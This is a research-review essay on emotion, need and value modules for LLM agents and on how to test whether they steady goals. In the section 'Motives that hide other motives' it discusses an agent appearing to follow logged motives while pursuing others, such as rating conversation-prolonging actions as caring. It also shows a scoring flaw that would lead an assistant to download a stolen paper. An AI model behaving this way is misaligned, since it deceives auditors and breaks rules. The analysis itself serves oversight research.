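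In *ZifaMem*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that makes software for AI companions, tested a memory system with and without a module that updates the companion's mood. When the memory system was on, the mood module made no measurable difference to any of five scores, including persona and emotional intelligence. When models had the raw conversation history instead, the module helped some and hurt others.

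This negative result is credible because the company built the module itself. But each test consisted of one reply to a replayed conversation, so it couldn't show whether the companion's mood changed believably over several days. Emotional history did help in another of the company's experiments, where replies based on the user's emotions over several turns beat replies based only on the latest turn by a net 39 percentage points.

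### Learned helplessness

PSYA's most striking result comes from a simulation of a classic psychology experiment. In the original, some students heard an unpleasant noise they could stop, while others heard one they could not. Later, everyone heard a noise that they could stop by turning a knob. Many of the students who couldn't stop the first noise also failed to stop the second, a pattern known as learned helplessness. Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 agents and measured how often they failed in 18 trials.

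| Version | First noise unstoppable | First noise stoppable | No first noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 13% | 11% |
| Generative Agents baseline | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| With emotion and mood | 55% | 7% | 4% |
| With self-reflection | 61% | 5% | 7% |
| Full PSYA | 53% | 11% | 7% |

The labels for stoppable and unstoppable noise are reversed in the paper's table. This must be a mistake, because in the paper's description of the original experiment, the students who could not stop the noise became helpless.

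The emotion module brought the agents' failure rates close to those of people. But self-reflection alone produced a failure rate of 61%, which contradicts Dong and colleagues' conclusion that agents don't become helpless without the emotion module. Agents can apparently give up without a stored mood if they conclude that they are powerless. Llama's training data probably included descriptions of learned helplessness, so either module may have prompted the model to reproduce a known result.

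The emotion module was less useful in other experiments. One tested the tendency to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. After a small request, 53% of people agreed to the large one, compared with 8% of baseline agents, 6% of agents with the emotion module and 33% of agents with self-reflection. No version reproduced an experiment on cognitive dissonance, in which people paid very little to lie about a boring task come to like it more. The results improved only after the researchers put much of the theory under test into the prompts, by offering ways to reduce dissonance and stating that an activity must be meaningful or well paid to be worth doing.

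Learned helplessness is also a clear case where making an agent more humanlike conflicts with keeping it on its goal. The baseline agents stopped the noise about 95% of the time, but the emotion module made them give up on a task they could still do.

### Delivery riders whose desires change

In PSYA an emotion can interrupt a task. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent*, go further and let it change what the agent wants. Their agents are food-delivery riders who care about income, health and social rank. The program calculates each rider's emotion from these:

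pleasure = constant × change in income

arousal = constant × change in stamina

dominance = a value based on income rank

The program updates the rider's desires only when the rider's emotion changes significantly. Suppose a rider who mainly wants money goes from sadness to surprise. The program checks the rider's state and finds that income and rank are fine but stamina is unusually low. Health becomes the top priority, and the program rewrites the objective in the prompt, so the rider may then turn down orders.

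The trigger can miss slow changes. If a rider loses the same amount of stamina every day while income and rank stay constant, all three numbers stay the same. The emotion doesn't change, so the program never checks the rider's health, however exhausted the rider becomes.

Ma and colleagues simulated six riders for 30 days and compared them with riders controlled by fixed rules, two kinds of machine learning, or GPT-4o. Riders with the emotional trigger accepted far fewer orders. The researchers consider this more human, because the others kept taking well-paid orders even though this harmed their health. They also report that competition among the riders developed more as it does in real delivery data. However, their formula for competition gives a lower value as incomes become more equal, although they say it should give a higher one.

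To test whether emotion and behaviour were related, they compared each group's daily income with its daily happiness. They used dynamic time warping, which stretches two curves in time to match them as closely as possible and adds up the remaining gaps. The gaps totalled 265 for riders with the emotional trigger, 274 for those trained by reinforcement learning and 326 for those using GPT-4o. The first two totals differ by only 3%, which is weak evidence from so few riders. The program also calculates pleasure from changes in income, so a match between income and happiness is partly built in.

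### Whether an emotional trigger steadies goals

An emotional trigger acts as a rule for when an agent reconsiders its desires. Ma and colleagues' riders should be steadier than an agent that rethinks its desires at every step, because their desires stay fixed between emotional changes. They should be less steady than an agent that has a fixed goal and a clear condition for dropping it, because one bad day's income could change a rider's priorities even if the original goal still made sense. Ma and colleagues didn't count how often desires changed or check whether the changes were justified, so their study doesn't show how large either effect is.

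Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*. They changed the model's emotional state by adjusting its activations, then measured how often an agent rejected its plan and made a new one. Less pleasant and less dominant states led to more replanning. At a strongly pleasant setting, the agent replanned 23% less often than in a neutral state. It completed the most tasks at a slightly unpleasant setting, where its success rate was 16% higher than in the neutral state. An agent in a pleasant state may replan less because it overlooks faults in its plan.

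How long the mood lasts would matter too. If brief emotions trigger the update, the shopkeeper could give up on restocking after one rude customer. With a slower mood, one rude customer would not trigger the update, but the shopkeeper might stay discouraged after the supplier had solved the problem, much like Subaharan's high-momentum agents. A safer design would let emotion prompt a review of the goal but require a separate condition, such as the supplier closing, before the program drops it.

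The delivery riders may not need emotion. The program already stores income, stamina and rank, so it could reconsider a rider's desires whenever stamina fell below a set level. This would also detect the slow exhaustion that the emotional trigger misses. A test of whether emotion adds anything would compare the two triggers on the same riders and count how often each one changed a desire without good reason.

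## Ranking competing needs and values

PSYA acts on the need, emotion or task with the highest priority, provided it exceeds a threshold. This rule doesn't set how long the agent should stay with its choice, and an agent that always serves its most urgent need may switch back and forth between two needs and never finish a long project. To prevent this, a designer can make the agent stay with a need until the need is well satisfied, or give it fixed values that rank long-term aims against hunger and tiredness.

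### Walking between lunch and a friend

Suppose the shopkeeper eats and unpacks crates in the shop, and the nearest friend is ten minutes' walk away. Hunger and loneliness each rise by one point every ten minutes, except that ten minutes of eating lowers hunger by three points and ten minutes of talking lowers loneliness by three. The shopkeeper attends to a need once it reaches 6, starting with the higher one if both have, and otherwise unpacks.

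The table starts with hunger at 6 and loneliness at 5, and each step lasts ten minutes. Without a latch, the shopkeeper stops serving a need as soon as it is below 6, but with one, the shopkeeper continues until the need reaches 0.

| Step | No latch | Hunger | Loneliness | Latch | Hunger | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eat | 3 | 6 | Eat | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | Walk | 4 | 7 | Eat | 0 | 7 |
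| 3 | Talk | 5 | 4 | Walk | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | Walk | 6 | 5 | Talk | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | Eat | 3 | 6 | Talk | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | Walk | 4 | 7 | Talk | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | Talk | 5 | 4 | Walk | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | Walk | 6 | 5 | Unpack | 6 | 2 |

Without the latch, the shopkeeper walks back at step 4 to unpack, arrives hungry, and repeats the same four steps forever. Eating and talking take half the time, and walking takes the rest. With the latch, the shopkeeper stays longer at each place and walks less often, so eventually about two steps in ten are spent unpacking.

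If loneliness has half the weight of hunger, the shopkeeper ignores it until it reaches 12. Even without a latch, the shopkeeper can then spend five of the first seven steps unpacking. After that, the walking back and forth resumes, with loneliness between 10 and 13 instead of between 4 and 7, and the unpacking stops for good. The lower weight would let the shopkeeper finish a small delivery but not a large one.

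In *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010) tested latches on simulated primates that eat, drink, groom one another and explore. Eating and drinking take priority because the animals die without them. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 5,000, that an animal spent on each activity, excluding travel time.

| Gap between starting and stopping levels | Eating | Drinking | Grooming | Exploring |
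|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 443 | 443 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 452 | 452 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 478 | 479 | 454 | 1,414 |
| 100 | 494 | 498 | 468 | 2,037 |

A small latch didn't help because the animals used up their reserves on the way to the next food or water.

A latch can also make an agent too persistent. An animal that needs only five more seconds of grooming may spend five minutes looking for another partner if its current one leaves. With the largest latch, one interruption during each activity reduced exploring from 2,037 steps to 1,119, and three reduced it to 57. When Rohlfshagen and Bryson let the animals reconsider their priorities at each interruption, exploring recovered to 1,723 steps with one interruption and 1,458 with three. This resembles Rao and Georgeff's compromise, in which an agent keeps its commitment until a significant change occurs.

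Real animals also persist in serving one need. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, offered hungry and thirsty mice food and water at equal distances. The mice chose the same reward in long runs, repeating their last choice more than 90% of the time when the needs were roughly balanced. If they had always served the larger need, they would have alternated regularly once the two were equal. They switched suddenly, at moments that seemed partly random, rather than continuing until they were full, as a strict latch would require.

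In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024) call this kind of persistence hysteresis, meaning that an action can continue with less support than it needed to start. But switching isn't always a fault. In *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, fruit flies alternated between activities, perhaps because each action partly satisfied one of several competing drives.

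Humanoid Agents has no rule that keeps a state active after its trigger has passed, so the long recoveries of characters who woke up ill probably came from the plans the language model wrote.

### Seven values in a household

A latch keeps an agent on its current activity, but it doesn't determine whether learning something new matters more than an evening of games. Some designers use values to decide this. Chen, Zhangshiyin and Song (2024) presented an early language-model example in *Towards Humanoid*. One module stores the agent's values and basic needs, another turns the values into specific goals, and a third adjusts individual actions to meet the needs. They compared it with a memory-driven agent in a world where all the other characters followed fixed scripts. Because only the agent being tested could take the initiative, differences in behaviour were easier to attribute to its design.

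Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, give this approach a more precise form. Their agent, ValuePlanner, lives alone in a simulated house with 94 objects and no assigned task. It has seven values, adapted from ten that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified:

- physiological security (food, rest and comfort)
- environmental security (safe, orderly surroundings)
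- hedonism (pleasure)
- stimulation (novelty and challenge)
- achievement (learning and finishing projects)
- stewardship (caring for the home)
- enrichment (making ordinary activities more meaningful, for example by tidying before relaxing)

The researchers dropped power, tradition and universalism because they saw no role for them in the daily life of somebody alone at home.

An agent's personality is a fixed list of weights, one for each value. Its aim is to maximise:

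value gain = sum over all steps and values of (weight × change in that value)

Suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 5 points of stewardship and subtracts 1 point of hedonism, while playing a game adds 5 points of hedonism. An agent with weights of 0.9 for stewardship and 0.2 for hedonism gains 4.3 from cleaning and 1.0 from the game. With the weights swapped, it gains 0.1 from cleaning and 4.5 from the game.

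The weights stay fixed, but the gains depend on the situation. Sleep is worth more to an exhausted agent, and wiping a table is worth less the second time. An ambitious agent can therefore, when tired, go to bed first, without any change in its personality.

ValuePlanner works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 receives the weights, the agent's physical condition and the state of the house, and writes a list of subgoals. Each describes a result, such as a full cup.
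2. Another call to the same model criticises the list, looking for missed opportunities and impractical steps. The first role then revises it, over as many as four rounds.
3. A conventional planning program, Fast Downward, works out the actions for the next subgoal, such as walking to the cup, picking it up and filling it.
4. After the agent acts, the model reviews the remaining subgoals, even if everything went well.

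Zhang and colleagues treat a failed search by the planning program as proof that a subgoal is impossible. But the program also stops after 15 seconds, so a possible but difficult subgoal might fail for lack of time.

The stored list works somewhat like a set of intentions, because the agent moves to the next subgoal instead of choosing again after every action. The weights have less direct control, because the model receives them as text and no code uses them to rank the possible plans. The program multiplies gains by weights only when it scores the finished run.

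### What raised ValuePlanner's score

The researchers compared ValuePlanner with four other agents, using five personalities and two starting conditions for each. All the agents received the same description of the seven values. GPT-5 rated how much each step changed each value. It also estimated the agent's priorities from its behaviour, and the researchers compared these estimates with the real priorities. An alignment score of 1 would mean a perfect match.

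| Agent | Value gain | Alignment with weights | Types of action used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A adaptation | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

ValuePlanner gained far more value than the simpler agents, but its behaviour reflected its assigned priorities no better than theirs did, so telling a model the weights was apparently enough to make it follow them. Value gain is a running total with no deduction for time, so an agent can score higher just by doing more. The critic checks whether the plan uses every object that could add value, which encourages this. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many steps each agent took.

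The critic accounts for most of ValuePlanner's advantage. Without it, ValuePlanner scored 12.42, barely more than the D2A adaptation. Two rounds of criticism raised the score to 14.61, and four raised it to 17.08. The other agents didn't get this extra checking, so the comparison can't show that ValuePlanner would handle values better if every agent made the same number of model calls.

Reviewing the subgoals after each success didn't raise the score either. A version that kept its original list scored 18.30, though scores varied so much that the difference may be chance. That version's actions failed slightly more often (5.1% against 3.0%). The researchers argue that the reviews make behaviour more coherent in ways the score doesn't capture, but they didn't measure this. As in Tileworld, frequent reconsideration helps little when the world changes slowly, and most changes in this house come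 from the agent's own actions.

The weights influence behaviour. From the same starting condition, an agent that valued hedonism relaxed, while one that valued stewardship cleaned. When the researchers shifted weight from one to the other in small steps, the gains shifted too. In a separate study, people who watched ValuePlanner's behaviour could guess its priorities better than chance. None of these tests ran long enough to show whether an agent's priorities stayed the same over several days.

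Zhang and colleagues argue that bodily needs can't settle a conflict between long-term aims such as achievement and pleasure. Their experiment doesn't test this, because no agent had only bodily needs. Their adaptation of D2A received all seven values and, unlike the original, chose among three whole plans. The original D2A also had non-bodily desires.

The argument holds for an agent whose only needs are hunger and tiredness, because once it is fed and rested, it has no reason to prefer studying to playing a game. But a designer could add a need for achievement that grows with every day without progress, which would give the agent a reason to study. Fixed weights instead add a preference that doesn't depend on how long ago the agent last studied. A fair test would give both kinds of agent the same planner and the same range of aims, and count how many long projects each one finished.

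### Scores with objections

Mikeda and Goertzel combine weights with needs. Their program uses the needs, and the urge each one produces, to calculate six "modulators" that affect how the agent thinks rather than what it wants: pleasantness, arousal, dominance, level of detail, focus, and attention to the outside world. High focus makes the current goals more stable, so it could keep the agent from switching too readily between needs, although the published scoring formula has no term for focus.

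The program scores each possible type of action by adding up its contribution to each goal:

contribution to a goal = weight × (geometric mean of reasons for) × (1 − objection)

The geometric mean of two reasons is the square root of their product, so an action that rates 0.9 for usefulness and 0 for feasibility gets 0, while an ordinary average would give it 0.45. The formula also multiplies by one minus each objection, so an objection of 0.95 removes 95% of the contribution. Mikeda and Goertzel say this gives serious safety concerns "veto-like force".

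But in their formula each objection belongs to one goal, so the action can still score well on the others. Suppose a research assistant gives competence a weight of 0.8 and legitimacy a weight of 0.2. Downloading a stolen copy of a paper rates 0.9 for competence and 0 for legitimacy, because the objection is total. Its score is still 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Telling the user that the paper isn't available rates 0.4 for competence and 1 for legitimacy, for a total of 0.52, so the assistant would download the stolen copy. To work as a veto, the objection would have to multiply the whole score or appear under every goal.

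The design combines these scores with a faster judgement based on the most pressing need. The fast judgement gets more weight when urgency and arousal are high, and less when the situation is ambiguous or risky. In one of the paper's invented examples, a student arrives in distress. The fast judgement favours empathising, while the slower, score-based one favours empathising and then guiding the student's breathing. The agent takes the second course.

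Finally, a "governor" limits how much the agent's motives change in one turn:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × proposed state

If the priority of caring for the user is 2 out of 10, a sad message suggests a new value of 8, and α is 0.25, the priority rises only to 3.5. A motive for preserving the agent's identity lowers α, and a motive for growth and exploration raises it.

### The stability condition

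The governor comes from MetaMo, an earlier framework for motivation that Goertzel helped to develop. MetaMo requires each update to be a contraction, meaning that it brings different states closer together:

distance after the update ≤ c × distance before + ε, where c is less than 1

Suppose the priority of caring is a single variable, and each turn sets it to half its old value plus 2. Two copies of the agent start at 2 and 8 and receive the same messages. After one turn they are at 3 and 6, then 3.5 and 5, then 3.75 and 4.5. Both approach 4, so the effect of one upsetting conversation fades.

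If each turn instead multiplied the priority by 1.5 and subtracted 2, a copy at 4 would stay there, but a copy at 4.1 would reach nearly 9.8 after ten turns. A contraction rules this out. The ε allows a lasting difference of up to ε / (1 − c), which is 0.4 if c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2.

An agent can be stable in this sense without keeping an assigned goal. If the designer wanted a priority of 8, the stable agent would still settle at 4. The condition also fits poorly with commitment. When ε is zero and the input stays the same, a contraction always settles at the same point, whatever happened before. But a latched shopkeeper at hunger level 3 may be eating or unpacking, depending on which came first. To allow both, ε would have to be large enough to cover the difference between them.

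The governor alone can't guarantee a contraction. With α at 0.2, the gap in the unstable example would still grow by 10% per turn, down from 50%. The governor would help more if the priority kept overshooting in alternating directions, because averaging the old and new states damps such swings.

Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they haven't completed the mathematical link between their scoring rule and this guarantee. One difficulty is that the agent picks the highest-scoring action, so a tiny change in its state can reverse a close choice. For example, silence might score 0.50 and a blunt challenge 0.51, but the two may lead to very different conversations. Their paper describes a design rather than a complete working system, although *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a page on the Hyperon project's forum, links to public code for MetaMo.

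### A drive without a reasoner

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, proposes a different way to set priorities, in which a small adaptive component, the "id", would learn what to continue, stop or change, and a language model, the "ego", would work out how to do it. The experiments tested only whether a drive could develop without any general reasoning. Each controller had 20 adjustable numbers and moved a body around a simulated Petri dish. A controller lasted longer if its body spent time near food, and when it expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to find food.

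In one of the three test worlds, the food moved and the body's rough guidance was out of date. The controllers came to use a local signal of the food's direction, and kept the body near the food 68%, 74% and 86% of the time in three runs. The best constant push, which used no sensors, kept it there 41% of the time. When Shkolnikov reversed the signal's left and right, populations that could no longer evolve fell below 1%, while those that kept evolving recovered to above the constant-push level in all three runs.

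These results show that a very simple component can acquire and revise a useful drive, but Shkolnikov didn't test whether it could guide a language model. The drive also had only one thing to seek, so the experiment provides no evidence about ranking several needs. A drive that keeps adapting could also move away from the goal its designer intended. In another of the test worlds, the controllers learned to push steadily backwards, which held the body just inside the feeding area without using the sensors.

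### Motives that hide other motives

Mikeda and Goertzel raise the objection that a system built with their approach might learn to look as if it follows its explicit motives while pursuing something else. They reply that designers should keep explicit motives but make every level open to inspection, including the stored needs, the chosen actions, the confidence in each estimate and the limits set by the governor.

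Such records could help an auditor catch some failures, such as an agent that repeatedly guessed instead of asking even though the log showed a strong need to reduce uncertainty. But the records are only as reliable as the estimates in them. If a language model supplies the ratings and has learned to keep users talking, it could rate every action that prolongs the conversation as caring. The program would then follow its own rules in choosing those actions, and the log would show a consistently caring agent.

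The backward push in Shkolnikov's experiment is a simpler example of the same problem. Time near food rose, as it would have if the controllers had learned to steer, and only a comparison with a push that used no sensors revealed that they hadn't. For a companion agent, an auditor could compare the logged needs with evidence the model didn't produce, such as whether users felt better a week later. Changing a stored need, as in the zero-level test of Humanoid Agents, would also help to identify a motive that appears in the log but doesn't affect behavior.

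## Separating the module's effect from extra information and computation

Changing a stored need can show that the need affects behaviour, but not that the agent needs a module. A program that counts the shopkeeper's tins every hour gives the model a fact it didn't have before. If the program also puts the goal back into the prompt, it acts as a reminder, and if it has the model review its plan, it adds computation. Any of these might steady an agent that stores no goals at all. Five controls can separate them:

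| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Give the prompt-only agent the same facts as text | Whether the information is enough |
| Give it the same number of model calls | Whether the extra computation is enough |
| Repeat its goal as often as the module does | Whether reminders are enough |
| Keep the module but scramble its values | Whether the values matter, or only having a record |
| Change one stored value | Whether behaviour follows that value |

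An ordinary ablation can change several things at once. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) simulates 52 weeks of agents' lives. Switching off its health module also removed the health warnings and the rule that lets agents die, so counting deaths would favour the version without the module, whatever the agents did. The researchers chose not to compare the two versions, partly for this reason.

### The same facts as text

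In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into a language model, a configuration (usually its prompt), memory and tools, so that researchers can change one part at a time. They moved agents built for one task to other tasks and compared each with the agent designed for that task, whose score they set to 1. In an auction game, the language model alone scored 0.62, an agent with memory 0.92, and an agent with all the components 0.99. The game depends on earlier transactions, so the language model alone mainly lacked information. These scores come from only ten auctions.

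Kuroki and colleagues also simulated stock traders during the US tariff announcements of April 2025. They added a news headline to the configuration, then a summary of research on tariffs to the memory, and finally a tool that fetched daily news. The traders placed 0.99 buy orders per sell order for a chemical company's stock at the start, 0.51 after the headline was added, 0.62 after the research summary and 0.44 after the news tool. The researchers say this isolates the effect of each component, but each one also added new text. The traders might have reacted the same way to the research summary if it had been in their prompt. With five trials per version, the rise from 0.51 to 0.62 may be noise.

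When researchers do supply the same facts as text, the results vary. In *Memory Beyond Recall* (2026), a model with the full history of past sessions in its prompt scored 58.2 on a benchmark of memory about users, and a structured memory that included inferred intentions scored only 1.1 points higher. By contrast, the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that replacing an active memory with a long prompt cut task completion from over 80% to about 45% when later sessions depended on earlier ones. The survey isn't entirely reliable, since it also describes how Smallville's characters behaved without reflection, which Park and colleagues never tested.

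Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a result from information theory that explains why text should be enough in principle. If a program computes a record from the agent's history, then:

information about the right answer in the record ≤ information about it in the history

An ideal reader could work out any record that is derived entirely from the history. A real model may overlook something in a long history, so such a record can still help by making it easier to find. The first point doesn't apply to a record that includes facts from elsewhere, such as a count of tins that the model never saw.

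### Equal computation

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of multi-agent team on questions that require combining several facts, giving every design the same limit on reasoning tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, they averaged 42.6% and 42.3%. The best team was ahead at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the text the agents worked from with random ones, a team that worked in steps and passed notes along did better than the single agent. These teams had no stored goals, but the results suggest that written intermediate records help most when the history is misleading.

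In customer service, a team of agents did much worse than a single agent when its tokens were limited. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. They compared one agent with a team of a planner, a database operator and a policy adviser. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation. Its success rate was still 28 percentage points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44), and about three quarters of that gap came from conversations in which it ran out of tokens. Without a limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

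Part of this loss may come from a fault in the team. Yang and Shi report that its planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and that only a quarter of its orders to change the database were carried out exactly as written. A goal module needs the same kind of check, because we can learn little about stored goals from a module that doesn't work as designed.

The choice of simple agent used as a baseline also matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four standard agent programs on 15 retail tasks. ReAct was the worst program for all three models. GPT-4o solved 40% of the tasks in ReAct and 67% in another program. D2A and ValuePlanner were both compared with ReAct, among other agents, so some of their advantage may reflect a weak baseline. A very simple agent can perform nearly as well as a complex one. According to the survey *From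 Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), an agent of about 100 lines of code solved 76.8% of a set of programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, while a far more complex one solved 77.6%.

Results from one model may not carry over to another. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a design with a separate planner, actor and rater beat ReAct on the harder questions with Claude models, but not with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

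Extra computation can also lower accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. The prompt-only agent should therefore have the same computation limit as the agent with the module, but should not have to use all of it.

### Scrambled and altered records

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested whether a plan helps because of its content or only because it adds text. Agents handling retail customers received either a prewritten plan for the task or words from the shop's policy in random order. Both texts had the same number of words and the same label. Across 265 matched pairs of runs, the real plan raised success by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The shuffled words were only 1.9 points better than no text, a difference that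 could be due to chance.

The plan's content evidently helped, but a model can easily ignore a jumble of words, so a readable plan for the wrong task would be a harder test. Whoever wrote the plans may also have known things that an agent couldn't know in advance. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the plan alone raised success from 38% to 48% at no extra cost. A version that added memory, repair and several checks cost more than five times as much and succeeded in only 36% of runs, although the sets of runs were not fully matched.

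Replacing an agent's record with another agent's can worsen predictions of its next action without worsening a long simulation. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) trained a small model to imitate simulated agents, then gave each agent the stored reasons of another agent from the same date. This made predictions one step ahead 4.5 points worse. When the simulation ran freely on its own predictions, the swap did not hurt performance, and the model still did 2.7 points better than one trained without any reasons.

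*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) added a reward for predictions during agents' training. In one set of matched runs, agents scored 43% without this reward, 69% with correct content, 81% with shuffled content and 87% with random words. The ranking varied between runs, but without the shuffled and random versions, the researchers could easily have credited the correct content with the whole gain.

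A good scramble changes as little else as possible. *ReplayLens* (2026) shuffles which value goes with which record but keeps the number of records, the timing of updates and the overall spread of values. For Humanoid Agents, this would mean giving John need levels from random other hours. His prompt would include "slightly lonely" just as often, but at random times. If he still phoned his son after long stretches alone, the stored level would not be the reason.

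Researchers can also scramble a record gradually. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) replaced a growing share of the signals from a chess engine to a language model with signals from other examples. Performance fell steadily even though the input stayed the same length.

Researchers can test a single value by copying a running agent and changing that value in one copy, much as Wang, Chiu and Chiu set one need to zero. They should run both copies several times, because randomness in the model's output can make even identical copies diverge.

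### A measure outside the module

If a program works to keep a number near its target, a good final number shows only that the program met its own target. In Humanoid Agents, for example, John's need for company could be recorded as met while he counted stock alone. Researchers should measure the outcome from a record that the module can't edit, such as a count of the tins on the shelf. Yang and Shi scored most conversations by the final state of the database or the customer's phone.

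A judge model's rating of human-likeness doesn't depend on the module, but it doesn't measure consistency. *PsyMem* (2025) counts a dialogue as human-like if GPT-4o takes it for one written by a person, and scores consistency separately. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) looks for ten kinds of inconsistent or uncooperative behaviour in real human conversations as well as simulated ones, so an agent can seem human without being consistent.

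Judges also miss some of the traits that matter here. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judge models' ratings of single answers correlated with human ratings at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. An agent shows deference when it lets other people talk it out of its goal. A narrower question is easier to judge. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a judge decide only whether a line agrees with a fixed reference, such as the persona description. This could work for persona drift, but counting actions is better for goals.

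### What 53 questions can detect

Even a well-controlled experiment can be too small. The BDI agent that Lawton and colleagues tested answered 5 of 53 questions correctly (9.4%) in a single pass. Suppose they had also run a prompt-only agent with that success rate, and the runs were independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need:

questions per agent ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

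Here p and q are the two success rates. With p at 0.094 and q at 0.30, the result is about 55 questions per agent. So with 53 questions per agent, the success rate would have to rise to about 30%, or 16 correct answers, for the difference to be detected four times in five. Detecting a doubling to 19% takes about 210 questions per agent.

Giving both agents the same questions can help, because researchers can then count the questions on which only one agent succeeds. If six questions were solved only with the module and none only without it, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.03), but one additional question solved only without the module would make chance plausible (p ≈ 0.13).

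The steps within a run resemble one another, so a long run provides less information than the same number of independent steps. If any two steps in a 400-step run have a correlation of 0.1, the run provides about as much information as 400 / (1 + 399 × 0.1) ≈ 10 independent steps. Results also vary between models and tasks. Yang and Shi's results varied 18.6 times as much between combinations of model and task as sampling error alone would predict.

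Noise can also make a module seem to help weak agents most. If a simple agent scores low partly through bad luck, the gain over that score will be too large. Even if the true gain is the same for every agent, a plot of gains against these scores will still have a slope of about −(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If λ is 0.8, the gain appears to fall by 0.2 points for each extra point on the simple agent's score. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's ability on separate tasks.

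### A 400-step test of stored goals

The trading simulation is a good basis for testing stored goals. Menon and colleagues found that most recent models resist its standard pressure, so a new test should focus on changes of goal. Each run could last 100 quarters, with about four actions per quarter. The agent starts by maximising profit. In quarters 21 to 40, the fund's owner has it cut emissions instead. It must then return to maximising profit and sell the stocks that no longer fit that goal. In quarter 71, the owner makes low emissions the permanent goal. Throughout the run, staff and clients also press for changes that only the owner may order. Without the permanent change, an agent that could never change its goal would look perfectly steady.

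The experiment needs four versions of the agent, all with the same model, tools and token limit:

| Version | Holdings and owner's orders repeated every quarter | Extra review call every quarter | Stored goal and list of unfinished sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | No | No | No |
| Matched prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stored goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scrambled record | Yes | Yes | List from another run |

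In the stored-goal version, a program changes the goal only when the owner orders it and keeps each sale on the list until the agent has made it. The matched prompt contains the same facts, including which goal each stock serves, but the model has to work out what is left to do. The scrambled list comes from the same quarter of another run, so it looks plausible but often names the wrong stocks.

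The main measure is the share of the portfolio that serves the current goal, averaged over quarters 21 to 100 and calculated from the simulator's records. Because the module works directly on the portfolio, the researchers should also score a duty that the module doesn't store, such as sending the owner a report every tenth quarter. In quarter 41, they could copy some runs, delete one stock from the stored list in the copies, and see whether the agent still sells it.

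Suppose the main measure has a standard deviation of 0.25 between runs, which a pilot would have to check, and an improvement of 0.10 would justify building the module. The number of runs needed is:

runs per version ≈ 2 × 7.85 × (0.25 / 0.10)² ≈ 98

With 100 runs per version and three models, the experiment would take 1,200 runs and about 480,000 actions.

For a given model, the result would count against the module if the 95% interval for its advantage over the matched prompt lay entirely below 0.10. If the true advantage were zero, the interval would typically run from about −0.07 to 0.07. A module that beat only the plain prompt would fail this test, because the facts, reminders or extra calls could explain its success. The result would also count against the stored list if the scrambled list worked just as well.
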